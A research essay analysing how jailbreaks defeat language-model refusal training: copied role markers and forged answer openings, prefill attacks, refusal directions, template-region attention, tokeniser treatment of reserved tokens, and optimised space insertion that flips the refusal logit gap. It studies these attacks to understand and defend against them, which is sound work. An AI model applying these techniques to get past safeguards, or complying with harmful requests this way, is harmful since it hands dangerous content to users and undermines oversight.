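| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Pattern rule and the copied marker after it | 100 | 72 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 6.8 |
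| List number | 100 | 76 | 98 | 100 | 98 | 5.6 |
| Forged opening | 98 | 0 | 28 | 100 | 90 | 36.8 |
| Forged opening and list number | 42 | 0 | 4 | 100 | 54 | 60 |

The last average is 60, not the 61.6 given in the paper's text, because the drops are 58, 100, 96, 0 and 46 points. The text also gives the matching fall in the harmful score as 1.936, but calculating it from the paper's table gives 2.26. Neither error changes the argument.

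The attack scored 100% on Mistral's model whatever the attacker left out, so we can't use that model to compare the parts of the attack. The model rarely refuses even without the attack. When Zhao and colleagues put AdvBench requests directly to an earlier version, 87% of the answers passed the keyword judge. Excluding Mistral raises the average drop from 6.8 to 8.5 points for the pattern rule and its marker, and from 36.8 to 46 points for the forged opening.

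Most of the 6.8-point drop comes from Llama 2, where 14 of the 50 requests stopped working. Only three stopped working on Llama 3.1, which could easily be luck. If the removal made no difference, three requests that worked in only one version of the attack would all work in the same version about a quarter of the time. For fourteen requests, the chance is about 1 in 8,000. The attack's success rate on DeepSeek didn't change, but its average harmful score fell from 4.96 to 4.14, so the removal probably weakened the attack there too.

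Neither removal isolates the effect of the markers. Removing the pattern rule and the marker after it leaves the copies inside the forged opening, while removing the forged opening takes out those copies along with the compliant words. The 6.8 points may therefore understate what the markers contribute, and the 36.8 may overstate what the words contribute. No row gives a success rate for a forged opening without any copied markers.

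In the bottom row, the opening and the list number are gone, so the attacker's message contains only the request, the pattern rule and one copied marker. Vicuna complied with 42% of these requests and DeepSeek with 54%, against about 3% and 6% when Zhao and colleagues asked directly. These seem to be real successes rather than refusals that a judge missed, because the successful attempts had average harmful scores of about 4.5 on Vicuna and 4.3 on DeepSeek, assuming every failed attempt scored the minimum of 1. On the two Llama models, this stripped-down version did no better than asking directly.

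So the rule and its marker can weaken refusals on some models by themselves. But they can't be doing this by making the real marker look like part of an answer already under way, because in this version the attacker hasn't started an answer. An odd formatting demand might have the same effect if it used dashes instead of markers, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

### Spacing and the gradient map

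If the model has to learn a pattern before it treats the real marker as part of that pattern, an irregular pattern should work less well. Zhao and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 with 300 requests from another collection, HEx-PHI. They placed the markers at random positions in the forged opening, keeping the expected number the same. The attack succeeded on 90.7% of requests, against 91.0% with regular spacing, a difference of one request. The average harmfulness score fell slightly, from 4.21 to 4.01.

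This counts against a strict version of their explanation, in which the opening follows the rule so exactly that the model predicts another marker at the next interval. It is consistent with a looser version, in which a model that has just processed several markers mid-sentence may ignore one more, wherever it falls. The test doesn't show whether the number of markers matters. Retries also make the comparison less clear, because the attack's last attempt uses a forged opening with no markers. Presumably that attempt was the same in both versions of the attack, so any request that succeeded only there counted as a success for both.

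Zhao and colleagues also tried to see which words of the prompt the model responds to. Again they used Llama 2. They took the probability $L$ that the answer starts the way this model's refusals usually start, and computed for each token $x_i$

$$g(x_i) = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i}\, v_i^{T}\right|,$$

where $v_i$ is the vector that identifies the token. A large $g$ means that a small change to that token's vector would change the probability of a refusal a lot. They added up the values within each word and coloured the prompt accordingly. The role markers and the list number came out dark, which they say may explain the attack's success.

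The map is weak evidence that the separators cancel the real marker, and parts of it may be evidence against cancellation. The formula takes an absolute value, so a marker that pushes the model towards refusing gets the same colour as one that pushes it away. If the real marker is among the dark words, the probability of a refusal still depends on it, which suggests the attack hasn't cancelled it. The map also covers only two prompts, both built around the same request. Without a map of an ordinary prompt for comparison, we can't rule out that role markers are dark in any conversation.

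### A cleaner test of the markers

Zhu and colleagues built a related attack, MetaBreak, that also puts a copied marker and a forged opening into the user's message. They expected the real marker to be a serious obstacle. A chat model has probably never been trained on several answers in a row with no user message between them, so it may not continue the forged one. MetaBreak therefore repeats the answer marker within the forged opening. The fragments between the markers give the model examples of an answer that continues across a marker, so that it will do the same at the real one.

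They tested four open models, all larger than those in the other ablation, on 440 requests. A model judge counted a success only if the answer would directly help with the request. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Version | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Phi-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 31.6 | 32.3 | 10.2 | 37.7 | 28.0 |
| Full attack | 87.3 | 45.2 | 45.5 | 69.8 | 62.0 |
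| Random ordinary tokens instead of reserved tokens | 37.7 | 34.3 | 11.4 | 31.1 | 28.6 |
| No repeated markers | 30.2 | 37.7 | 10.2 | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| Opening forced on the model, no marker after it | 86.6 | 55.2 | 54.8 | 68.6 | 66.3 |

The attack worked about as well as asking directly when random ordinary tokens replaced the reserved ones. The committee that accepted the paper for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy found this convincing evidence that the reserved tokens make the attack work. It is good evidence, but a random token adds nonsense to the prompt as well as removing the marker's meaning. On Phi-4, the version with random tokens did worse than asking directly, so the nonsense may have weakened the attack somewhat. A neutral separator such as a dash would have been a fairer substitute.

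The last two rows bear directly on the real marker. When an experimenter with full control of the model forces its answer to begin with the compliant opening, and no marker follows, the average success rate is 66.3%. When the opening is in the user's message and the real marker follows it, the rate is 29.0%, barely above asking directly. So on these models, the real marker seems to interrupt the forged answer. Repeating the markers raises the average rate to 62.0%, which recovers nearly nine-tenths of the loss, but on Qwen 2.5 it recovers less than half.

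The 29.0% in this comparison comes from Zhu and colleagues' test of an existing attack, the "message overflow" version of ChatBug, which they describe as similar. They didn't test their own prompts with the repeated markers deleted, so other differences between the prompts could account for part of the gap.

Still, the gap is far larger than the 6.8 points in the other ablation. The two figures aren't really comparable, because the models, requests and judges all differ. The forged openings differ too, and the few stock words in MetaBreak may depend more on the markers than the longer, tailored opening in SQL Injection Jailbreak does.

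Zhu and colleagues also read 190 failed attempts. Only 28.4% were outright refusals. In 38.9% the model continued from the forged opening but wrote something harmless, and in another 17.9% it gave some harmful content and then changed course. The remaining 14.7% were successes that the judge had missed. If the sample is representative, the model refused the full attack outright in only about one attempt in nine. A success rate therefore counts attempts in which the model both continued past the real marker and supplied what the request asked for, and only the first of these bears on cancellation.

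Even if the model carries on past the marker, the attack may not have "commented it out". In Zhu and colleagues' account, the marker can keep its ordinary meaning, "an answer starts here", in a conversation where answers arrive in instalments. Both explanations predict much the same success rates, so ablations that only count successes can't distinguish them.

### What an answer marker does in the middle of an answer

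An answer marker that nothing has cancelled can make a model refuse even partway through a harmful answer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this as a defence in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They gave models the beginning of a harmful answer, from dozens to thousands of tokens long, as if the models had written it themselves. Without the inserted marker, most models continued the answer. When they inserted the marker partway through and let the model write up to 20 more tokens, models began refusing again. On most models with strong refusal training, the refusal rate exceeded 95% at every length.

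The real marker after a forged opening is in a similar position, so it should also bring refusals back, which agrees with the 29.0% in MetaBreak. If so, an attack that succeeds despite the real marker has somehow weakened or outweighed a strong effect. The parallel is imperfect because Zhang and colleagues inserted their marker into a genuine answer turn, with no earlier instruction that markers belong there.

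Under a rival explanation, the separators don't need to cancel the real marker. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models infer who wrote a passage mainly from how it sounds. The researchers put identical web text inside different role markers and trained a simple classifier, a "role probe", to recover the role from the model's internal state. Since only the markers varied, the probe could learn only their effect. They then applied the probe to real conversations. On one open model, it gave text in the style of the model's private reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% inside markers that assigned the text to the user.

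If answers work the same way, a forged opening in the model's own style could pass as the model's writing with or without copied markers. This would explain why Vicuna and DeepSeek complied just as often after Zhao and colleagues removed the pattern rule. But style can't be the full explanation, because the attack in MetaBreak stopped working when the reserved tokens were removed, even though the compliant words stayed in place. A few stock words may show too little of the model's style to be mistaken for its writing. If so, markers would matter most when the opening is short, but nobody seems to have tested this.

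### An experiment that would decide it

The ablations support the claim that copied markers matter, and much more on some models than on others. They don't establish that the real marker is "commented out". Anyone who runs an open model could test this directly by leaving the real marker off and comparing the results.

Let $U$ be everything before the real marker $T_{ap}$, and let $T_c$ be the first few words of the continuation that the forged opening calls for. The cost of the real marker is

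$$C(U) = \log p(T_c \mid U) - \log p(T_c \mid U + T_{ap}).$$

If the continuation has a probability of 0.30 without the real marker and 0.03 with it, $C$ is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. If the attack cancels the marker, $C$ is zero. The experimenter would compute $C$ for a forged opening with no copied markers, the same opening with markers, and the same opening with dashes in place of the markers, each with and without the pattern rule. Zhao and colleagues should expect a high $C$ for the plain opening and a $C$ near zero for the opening with markers. If dashes lower $C$ just as much, the effect comes from interrupted sentences in general and has little to do with role markers.

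The requests should be harmless at first, such as how to boil an egg, so that refusals don't interfere with testing whether the model treats a marker as content. If the forged opening of an answer ends in "1.", the model either writes the first step or starts a new answer.

The next test would use harmful requests and measure the model's internal state at the real marker. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) describe a suitable measure in *J-Anchor*. They project the internal state onto directions associated with words such as "sorry" and "cannot", then scale the result so that zero is the average for harmless prompts. When they forced a compliant opening on a model, this refusal score started high at the answer marker and fell to about zero by the end of the opening. They did not test the case that matters here, a second marker after the opening. Zhang and colleagues found that the token naming the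 model's role often gave the clearest sign of harmful content, so the measurement should include that token.

If the refusal score stays near zero at the real marker, and the marker's effect is also near zero, it is fair to say the separators have "commented out" the marker. If the score jumps back up but the model still complies, the real marker is still working and the rest of the prompt has outweighed it.

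## Why a forged opening can defeat refusal training

Removing the forged opening weakened SQL Injection Jailbreak far more than removing the pattern rule did. The opening puts a first sentence agreeing to the request where the model's answer would begin, without giving a reason to comply or disguising the request. This could have a large effect if refusal training mostly changes how a model starts its answers.

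Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that current training has most of its effect on the first few tokens of an answer, where it makes a refusal likely. They call this "shallow safety alignment". If a forged opening already supplies those tokens and they comply with the request, the model continues much like its base model, which had no refusal training.

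The product formula for the probability of an answer shows why this is hard to notice. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $h_1$ the first token of a harmful answer and $h_{>1}$ the rest:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.5. The model then gives this answer once in 2,000 attempts and looks safe in an ordinary test. But anyone who can supply $h_1$ gets the rest of the answer half the time.

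### Evidence that the training is shallow

Refusals start in very few ways. When Qi and colleagues put the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI to Llama 2, 96.1% of the answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then forced such openings on base models and measured how often the answers were harmful, in per cent:

| Forced opening | Llama 2 base model | Gemma base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
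| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

A base model's training data contains many human refusals, and people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to help. So refusal training can make a model look safe just by making these few words likely.

To check whether training really takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 had written. At each position $k$ they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

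$$D_k = \sum_t p_{\text{chat}}(t \mid x, h_{<k}) \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(t \mid x, h_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(t \mid x, h_{<k})}.$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens $t$. If the chat model starts with "I" 95% of the time and "Sure" 5% of the time, while the base model starts with "I" 10% of the time and "Sure" 90% of the time, $D_1$ is about 2. If the two models agree, $D_1$ is zero. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

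Some of that fall in divergence could be natural, because the later tokens of any answer are easier to predict and two models tend to agree on them. But when Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to refuse partway through harmful answers, the divergence at later tokens rose a lot, so the agreement before that training wasn't inevitable.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse after a compliant opening. People who write example answers don't naturally start helping with a crime and then refuse mid-sentence. In reinforcement learning, trainers score answers that the model itself produces. Once the model reliably refuses from the first word, it almost never produces a compliant opening, so the scoring rarely penalises a harmful continuation.

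A fine-tuning experiment gives more direct evidence. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they repeated the training with a penalty that kept the first five tokens of each answer close to the original model's predictions, and constrained later tokens only weakly, the rate was only 4.6%.

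### Prefilled answers

If refusal training is shallow, a compliant opening should be enough to get past it. Qi and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 by prefilling the start of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. The continuations were harmful 42.1% of the time with five prefilled tokens, 51.5% with ten, and 57.0% with forty.

The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests with nothing prefilled, so a short harmful opening undoes most of the effect of the chat model's refusal training. The comparison is rough, because the base model would probably have given more harmful answers if it had also started from a harmful opening.

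Newer models have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues, who reinserted answer markers to bring refusals back, also tested models without the reinsertion. Prefilling 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% on models including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate fell below 25% with 100 tokens.

A model can do well in general safety tests and still have this weakness. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranked both sizes of gpt-oss among the three safest of 32 open models. It also tested eight commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and warned about services that let users write the start of an answer.

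If a forged opening works like a prefill, its success rate should rise steeply with the first few tokens and then level off. Its content should matter too. The prefills in these experiments were the beginnings of real harmful answers, whereas a forged opening usually just agrees to help and restates the request. That may be why Zhao and colleagues found "Sure, here is" too weak by itself.

### The template region

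A model computes its state at each position partly from the states at earlier positions, with attention weights determining how much each one contributes. Many components, called attention heads, do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The model processes the request and the template text after it before predicting the first word of an answer, so the likelihood of a refusal depends on what it computed at those positions.

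Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, studied the fixed tokens between the user's message and the answer, which they call the template region. This region includes the real answer marker. Its tokens are the same for every request, but the model's internal state at each token depends on everything before it.

In a comparison of harmful and harmless requests of equal length on six open models, attention at the last position before the answer tended to shift from the request towards the template region when the request was harmful. One head in Llama 3 attended to the noun "tea" when the request was harmless, but to the token naming the model's role when it was harmful.

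The researchers also tested whether refusal depends on the template region, since a shift in attention doesn't prove that it does. They ran each model on a harmful request, but replaced the values that selected attention heads passed on from the template region with values from a harmless request. Replacing the values for a few important heads moved the model's internal state a long way towards compliance. Replacing the values from the request itself had much less effect.

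When Leong and colleagues kept the template replacement in place while the models wrote their answers, the models complied about as often as under three established jailbreaks, and some complied more often. The harmful request stayed in the input unaltered. The researchers conclude that the models rely too heavily on a summary of the request that forms in the template region, and they call this reliance template-anchored safety alignment.

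They then measured a harmfulness signal inside Llama 3 during jailbreaks that used no copied markers. In failed attacks, the signal at the last template positions started low and rose sharply in the model's middle layers (the middle stages of its computation), while in successful attacks it rose only modestly.

This predicts a low harmfulness signal at the real marker whenever the copied-marker attack succeeds. The prediction for the copied marker is less clear, because that marker sits between the request and the forged opening, and the model may form one summary there and another at the real marker. Nobody seems to have tested which summary a refusal would depend on.

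Models don't need the exact wording of one template to recognise a harmful request. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) compared each model's own template with a generic one and found that the internal states for malicious and normal questions diverged in much the same way with both. This is compatible with the results of Leong and colleagues, since a model could recognise harm in any format and still rely on the tokens before the answer to turn that recognition into a refusal.

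### A direction for refusal

The signals that these experiments measure have their origin in an earlier discovery. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests and recorded the internal state at the template tokens after each one. They then subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \text{mean state}_{\text{harmful}} - \text{mean state}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

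Each state is a long list of numbers, so $r$ is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues computed it at several positions and layers and kept the version that best controlled refusals. They could then erase it from any state $v$ by subtracting the part that lies along it, where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one:

$$v' = v - \hat r\,(\hat r^{T} v).$$

When the researchers erased the direction everywhere, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one of Google's Gemma models declined to give the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

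They also studied a jailbreak that adds a string of odd characters after the request. On a small Qwen model, this suffix lowered activation along the refusal direction to about the level for harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The suffix also shifted the attention of the heads that contributed most to this direction from the request to the suffix itself.

A forged opening also comes after the request, so it might draw attention away from the request in the same way. If so, the refusal direction should be weak at the real marker, and the heads that normally produce it should attend to the forged opening. The evidence is thin, since Arditi and colleagues examined one suffix on one model and say their analysis is incomplete.

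Later research has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, which found that families of directions could control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found a different direction for each, although adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Even in the original experiments, after the direction was erased, the smallest Llama 2 complied with 79.9% of harmful requests with no system prompt but only 22.6% with its default system prompt.

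It is also unclear what the original direction represents. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in both their harmfulness and the refusals they draw, so the subtraction mixes the two. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing prompts that a model refused with prompts that it didn't.

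### Recognising harm without refusing

Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (who did not write SQL Injection Jailbreak) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in model activations. They measured the harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and the refusal direction at the template token after it. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used both directions to see what jailbreaks do inside Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. DAN, which asks the model to play a character without rules, left the harmfulness signal intact but suppressed the refusal signal. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppressed both.

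PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewording the request, suppressed the harmfulness signal. The refusal signal was active before the answer started, but the model complied anyway, so a strong refusal signal at that point evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal.

Chua and colleagues then took measurements while the model was writing its answer, using new directions computed from the first 32 answer tokens. Under DAN and PAIR, both signals returned to about the level seen with openly harmful requests, but under CodeAttack they stayed much weaker. So under DAN and PAIR, the model represented its own answer as harmful but continued writing it.

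Chua and colleagues describe the returning refusal signal as "too late" to change the answer. This fits shallow alignment, in which a refusal that hasn't started within the first few tokens probably won't start at all. But the measurements show only that the signal and a harmful answer occurred together. The researchers took each attack's reading at the token where its signals peaked, so the readings give little evidence of how early the signals returned.

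An intervention by Leong and colleagues suggests that the model can still refuse at this stage. They monitored the harmfulness signal as the model wrote and strengthened it whenever it passed a threshold. This cut PAIR's success rate on Llama 3 from 56.6% to 16.2%, so the signal may be too weak to stop an answer, rather than just too late.

Part of the prediction for the copied-marker attack follows from how these models work. They process text from left to right, so the state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. SQL Injection Jailbreak puts the request first and keeps it whole. If the tokeniser splits the text in the same way, the model's state at the end of the request is therefore the same as if someone had sent the request alone. Text that the attacker adds afterwards cannot lower the harmfulness signal at that position.

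The attack can only interfere after the model has recognised harm in the request, by changing how the model uses that recognition. If so, the pattern should resemble DAN's, with harm recognised in the request, refusal suppressed at the real marker, and both signals returning during the answer. A strong refusal signal at the real marker in successful attacks would rule out suppression as the explanation.

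### A forged opening is not a true prefill

In an attack through the user's message, the real answer marker comes after the compliant words instead of before them, so the evidence on prefilling doesn't directly apply. According to the template, the next token is the first token of a new answer, where shallow training has the most effect. If shallow alignment were the only factor, a forged opening should therefore usually fail, as it did in the MetaBreak experiments without repeated markers.

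Shallow alignment can explain the successes only with a further assumption. One possibility is that the copied markers cancel the real one, as Zhao and colleagues intended, so the model is effectively continuing a prefill. The other is that the model does start a new answer, but is more likely to comply because the conversation already contains a compliant reply.

The second possibility closely resembles GCG, which searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin with words such as "Sure, here is". In GCG, the model writes the compliant opening itself, after the real marker. A forged opening could have the same effect just by serving as an example. Copied markers might strengthen the example, but they wouldn't need to cancel anything.

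The wording of successful answers would help show whether the model is continuing the forged answer or starting again. It should go straight to the content of the first list item if it is continuing, but should often write its own "Sure" first if it is starting again. Measurements of the logit gap between refusal and compliance words at the first token are also relevant to the second possibility.

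A further problem comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones using the model's internal state. The classifier was more than 99.5% accurate at an answer marker inserted partway through an answer, and consistently more accurate there than at the last ordinary token.

Removing the pattern rule, which makes the model write answer markers throughout its answer, made the attack on Llama 2 less successful. The rule should instead have led to refusals, because the model recognizes harm most clearly at those markers, so they can't have had their usual effect on Llama 2. Perhaps instructing a model to write the markers, or having it repeat them, weakens the link between a marker and a refusal, but nobody has measured the harmfulness signal at markers that a model writes under such a rule.

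Most of the evidence on mechanisms has the same gap. Leong and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues, and Chua and colleagues studied personas, reworded requests, code and optimised suffixes, none of which copies a role marker. Their results make it plausible, but don't show, that a forged opening suppresses refusal at the last tokens before the answer.

### Models trained to recover

If shallow training is the cause, deeper training should make models more resistant to prefills. Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama 2 on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. The success rate of prefills five to forty tokens long fell from 42.1–57.0% to 2.8–4.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found a similar link with a different training method, which suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100 of an answer and made models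 more resistant to prefills.

Recovery training becomes less effective as the harmful answer gets longer. Zhang and colleagues found that models with this training refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, said in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment was necessary but not sufficient. But a forged opening is only about a sentence long, well within the range where recovery training works.

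This training may not carry over to forged openings. The harmful words in the training examples come after the real marker, while a forged opening comes before it, in the user's message. A model could learn to stop its own harmful answers without learning anything about answers forged by a user. Qi and colleagues' results on GCG, where the attacker's text also comes before the real marker, suggest that at least some of the protection carries over. The same training cut GCG's success rate on HEx-PHI from 36.5% to 18.4%, a much smaller improvement than against prefills.

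## Tokenisation: recognising markers and splitting words

A model learns its answer marker as a particular sequence of token IDs. A copy of the marker is sure to have the same effect only if the tokeniser gives it the same IDs. Tokenisers matter in a different way for jailbreaks that put spaces inside words, because a space changes the tokens that make up the word.

### Which answer markers are reserved tokens

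A marker typed into a prompt can become a reserved token only if the model's chat template uses a reserved token for that marker. Most of the five open models in SQL Injection Jailbreak don't use one to mark the start of the answer.

Vicuna uses an ordinary word as a role marker, and Zhao and colleagues list one for DeepSeek's model too. Nobody is likely to reserve a word that often appears in normal prose.

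The documentation for Llama 2 is less clear. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists the bracketed strings around the user's message under "special tokens", but links only the start and end tokens to the tokeniser. Zhao and colleagues give the same answer marker for Llama 2 and Mistral. Mistral AI says this marker was ordinary text in its first models, so it is almost certainly ordinary text in Llama 2 too.

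According to Mistral's *Templates*, version 0.2 of its model uses the company's first tokeniser, which has no reserved tokens for roles, and version 0.3 uses a later one that has them. Zhao and colleagues name version 0.2 in their main results and version 0.3 in their component and defence tests. Their description of the set-up mentions only 0.2, so one of the labels may be a mistake.

The remaining model is Llama 3.1. In Meta's description of the Llama 3 format, two reserved tokens enclose the role's name, which is an ordinary word.

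| Model | Answer marker | Would blocking reserved tokens affect the copied marker? |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Ordinary text | No |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary text | No |
| Llama 2 | Almost certainly ordinary text | No |
| Mistral, version 0.2 | Ordinary text | No |
| Mistral, version 0.3 | Reserved token | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 | Reserved tokens around an ordinary word | Yes |

For the last two models, the outcome depends on the software that converts the messages to tokens. Mistral explains that its own library converts the separate messages directly to token IDs, while Hugging Face's library first joins everything into one string. Once a typed marker and a genuine one are in the same string, the tokeniser cannot tell them apart.

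Willison thought that Hugging Face's template function should handle typed markers correctly, but wanted confirmation. The survey of 256 tokenisers suggests that it doesn't by default. Zhao and colleagues used this function for all their open models, so the markers they copied into Llama 3.1 prompts presumably got the same IDs as the real ones.

If user input isn't encoded properly, reserved tokens may help the attacker, because any copy the tokeniser recognises gets exactly the same IDs as the genuine marker. A marker made of ordinary text, however, can get different IDs depending on the spaces and letters around it, so a copy that looks perfect on screen may differ from the genuine marker by a token or two.

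### Does the reserved ID matter?

In the MetaBreak experiments, the attack stopped working when random ordinary tokens replaced the reserved ones. But random tokens also lack the marker's wording, so this doesn't show whether the marker would have worked if the tokeniser had split it into ordinary tokens.

A cleaner test would use the setting in Hugging Face's library that encodes typed markers as ordinary text. An experimenter could run the same jailbreak on Llama 3.1, encoding the user's message with and without this setting, so that only the token IDs differed. Zhao and colleagues didn't do this, and their results are only indirect evidence.

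Their attack succeeded on at least 96% of AdvBench requests on every open model, as scored by the keyword judge, whatever kind of marker the model used. In the component tests, removing the pattern rule and the marker after it reduced the attack's success more on Llama 2, whose marker is ordinary text, than on Llama 3.1, whose marker has a reserved ID. If the marker worked mainly because of its reserved ID, a larger drop on Llama 3.1 would be more likely, although the two models differ in many other ways.

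On GPT-4, an exact copy of the marker and a slightly altered one each succeeded on 70% of requests. The altered string doesn't match the reserved token, so the tokeniser would have had to split it into ordinary tokens. But OpenAI's software may have encoded both versions as ordinary text, and Zhao and colleagues weren't sure that GPT-4 uses this marker at all.

In its published sample answer, Vicuna obeyed the pattern rule but capitalised the marker differently from the template. Tokenisers usually treat capital and small letters as different characters, so Vicuna was probably writing different tokens from the ones that open its turns. This could explain why the markers in its answer didn't bring refusals back, but it can't explain the same result on Llama 2, which copied the marker exactly in its sample.

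Software that encodes every typed marker as ordinary text would still leave the forged words unchanged. Ye and colleagues tested a related forgery, in which the user's message contains text written in the style of the model's private reasoning, and it succeeded in 61% of attempts on average. When another model rephrased the same arguments without that style, the rate fell to 10%. The role markers around the message were the same in both versions, so the difference came from the wording. Forged answers may not work in exactly the same way as forged reasoning, but a filter for reserved tokens would miss a convincing style in either.

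### How a space changes a word

Byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary by repeatedly joining the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text. At first, every character is a separate piece. Suppose the sample contains "tea" five times, "pot" four times, "teapot" three times, and "ten" and "hot" twice each. The algorithm then makes these merges:

| Merge | Pieces joined | Times they occur together | New token |
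|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + e | 10 | te |
| 2 | o + t | 9 | ot |
| 3 | te + a | 8 | tea |
| 4 | p + ot | 7 | pot |
| 5 | tea + pot | 3 | teapot |

A real vocabulary needs tens of thousands of merges, and many tokenisers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of characters. To tokenise new text, the program applies the saved merges in their original order. The lowercase word "teapot" becomes a single token after all five merges.

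Now somebody types "te apot". Tokenisers of this kind generally split text at spaces before applying merges, so no merge can join letters across the space. The first part becomes "te". In the second, merges 2 and 4 make "pot", leaving "a" on its own. Ignoring the space itself, the model receives "te", "a" and "pot".

The model no longer gets the vector for "teapot" and has to work out from three other vectors that the text is about a teapot. Models can often do this because the web text they were trained on contains many typing errors.

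Refusal training is much narrower. If its harmful requests are all neatly typed, the model may learn to refuse a request when certain words appear as whole tokens, but not when the same words are split into pieces. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, by Li, Wu and Liu of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tests this explanation.

### The logit gap

Before a model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, it gives each one a raw score called a logit. Li, Wu and Liu look at the scores for the first token of the answer. They take a short list $R$ of words that tend to open refusals, such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and a list $A$ of words that tend to open compliant answers, such as "Sure" and "Here". The logit gap is

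$$\text{gap} = \max_{r \in R} \text{logit}(r) - \max_{a \in A} \text{logit}(a).$$

A positive gap means the top refusal word is more likely than the top compliance word. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, so the refusal word is $e^{\text{gap}}$ times as likely as the compliance word. If "Sorry" has a logit of 12 and "Sure" has a logit of 10, the gap is 2 and "Sorry" is about seven times as likely.

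The program for inserting spaces keeps the space that lowers the gap most, then searches for the next one. It needs the model's scores, so someone with only a chat window couldn't run it directly.

For one harmful request to a small Qwen 3 model, eight spaces lowered the gap from 23 to −5. Without the spaces, the best refusal word was about ten billion times as likely as the best compliance word. With them, the compliance word was about 150 times as likely as the refusal word.

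They ran the program on 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with five models. It reversed the gap on 80–100% of the requests that had a positive gap to begin with. Gemini, Google's model, then judged 167 of the resulting answers, from four of the models:

| Model | Positive gap at first | Gap reversed | Answers judged | Wholly harmful | Partly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
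| Qwen 3 | 49 | 42 | 41 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 | 41 | 41 | 41 | 5 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 | 49 | 39 | 39 | 10 | 12 |
| Mistral | 50 | 46 | 46 | 12 | 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 49 | 41 | – | – | – |

In total, 48% of the judged answers were harmful, but only 18% were wholly harmful. The other 30% answered part of the request or added significant caveats. Gemini judged only the first 300 characters of each answer, so it could have missed harmful details later on.

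The gap predicts refusals fairly well on ordinary requests. Across 400 tests on four models, the models never refused when the gap was below zero and refused 94% of the time when it was above 20. The prediction was nearly perfect on Llama 3.1 and much weaker on Qwen 2.5. But a model that doesn't refuse may still fail to help. In one example, the model treated the broken-up text as a typing error and said the request was unclear.

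### Is the splitting responsible?

The high reversal rates don't settle this, because the program chose each space for its effect on the gap. With randomly placed spaces, the gap on Qwen 3 reversed for only 29% of requests, compared with 86% with the chosen spaces. So any explanation has to account for what is special about the chosen positions.

Li, Wu and Liu argue that letter swaps break up the words that make a request harmful. They tested about 520,000 single-letter swaps throughout the HarmBench requests, across four models. Every swap changed the tokens, but only 13–25% moved the gap by more than one point, so a change in tokenisation is evidently not enough by itself. The swaps with this larger effect tended to fall in words that Gemini had separately labelled as safety-critical.

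They also tried eight kinds of unusual Unicode characters on Qwen 3. These changed the token sequence without splitting the important words, and moved the gap by 0.48 points on average, compared with 1.07 for ordinary inserted spaces. The difference is in the predicted direction, but this was one small model, and both averages are far smaller than the 28-point fall in the showcase example.

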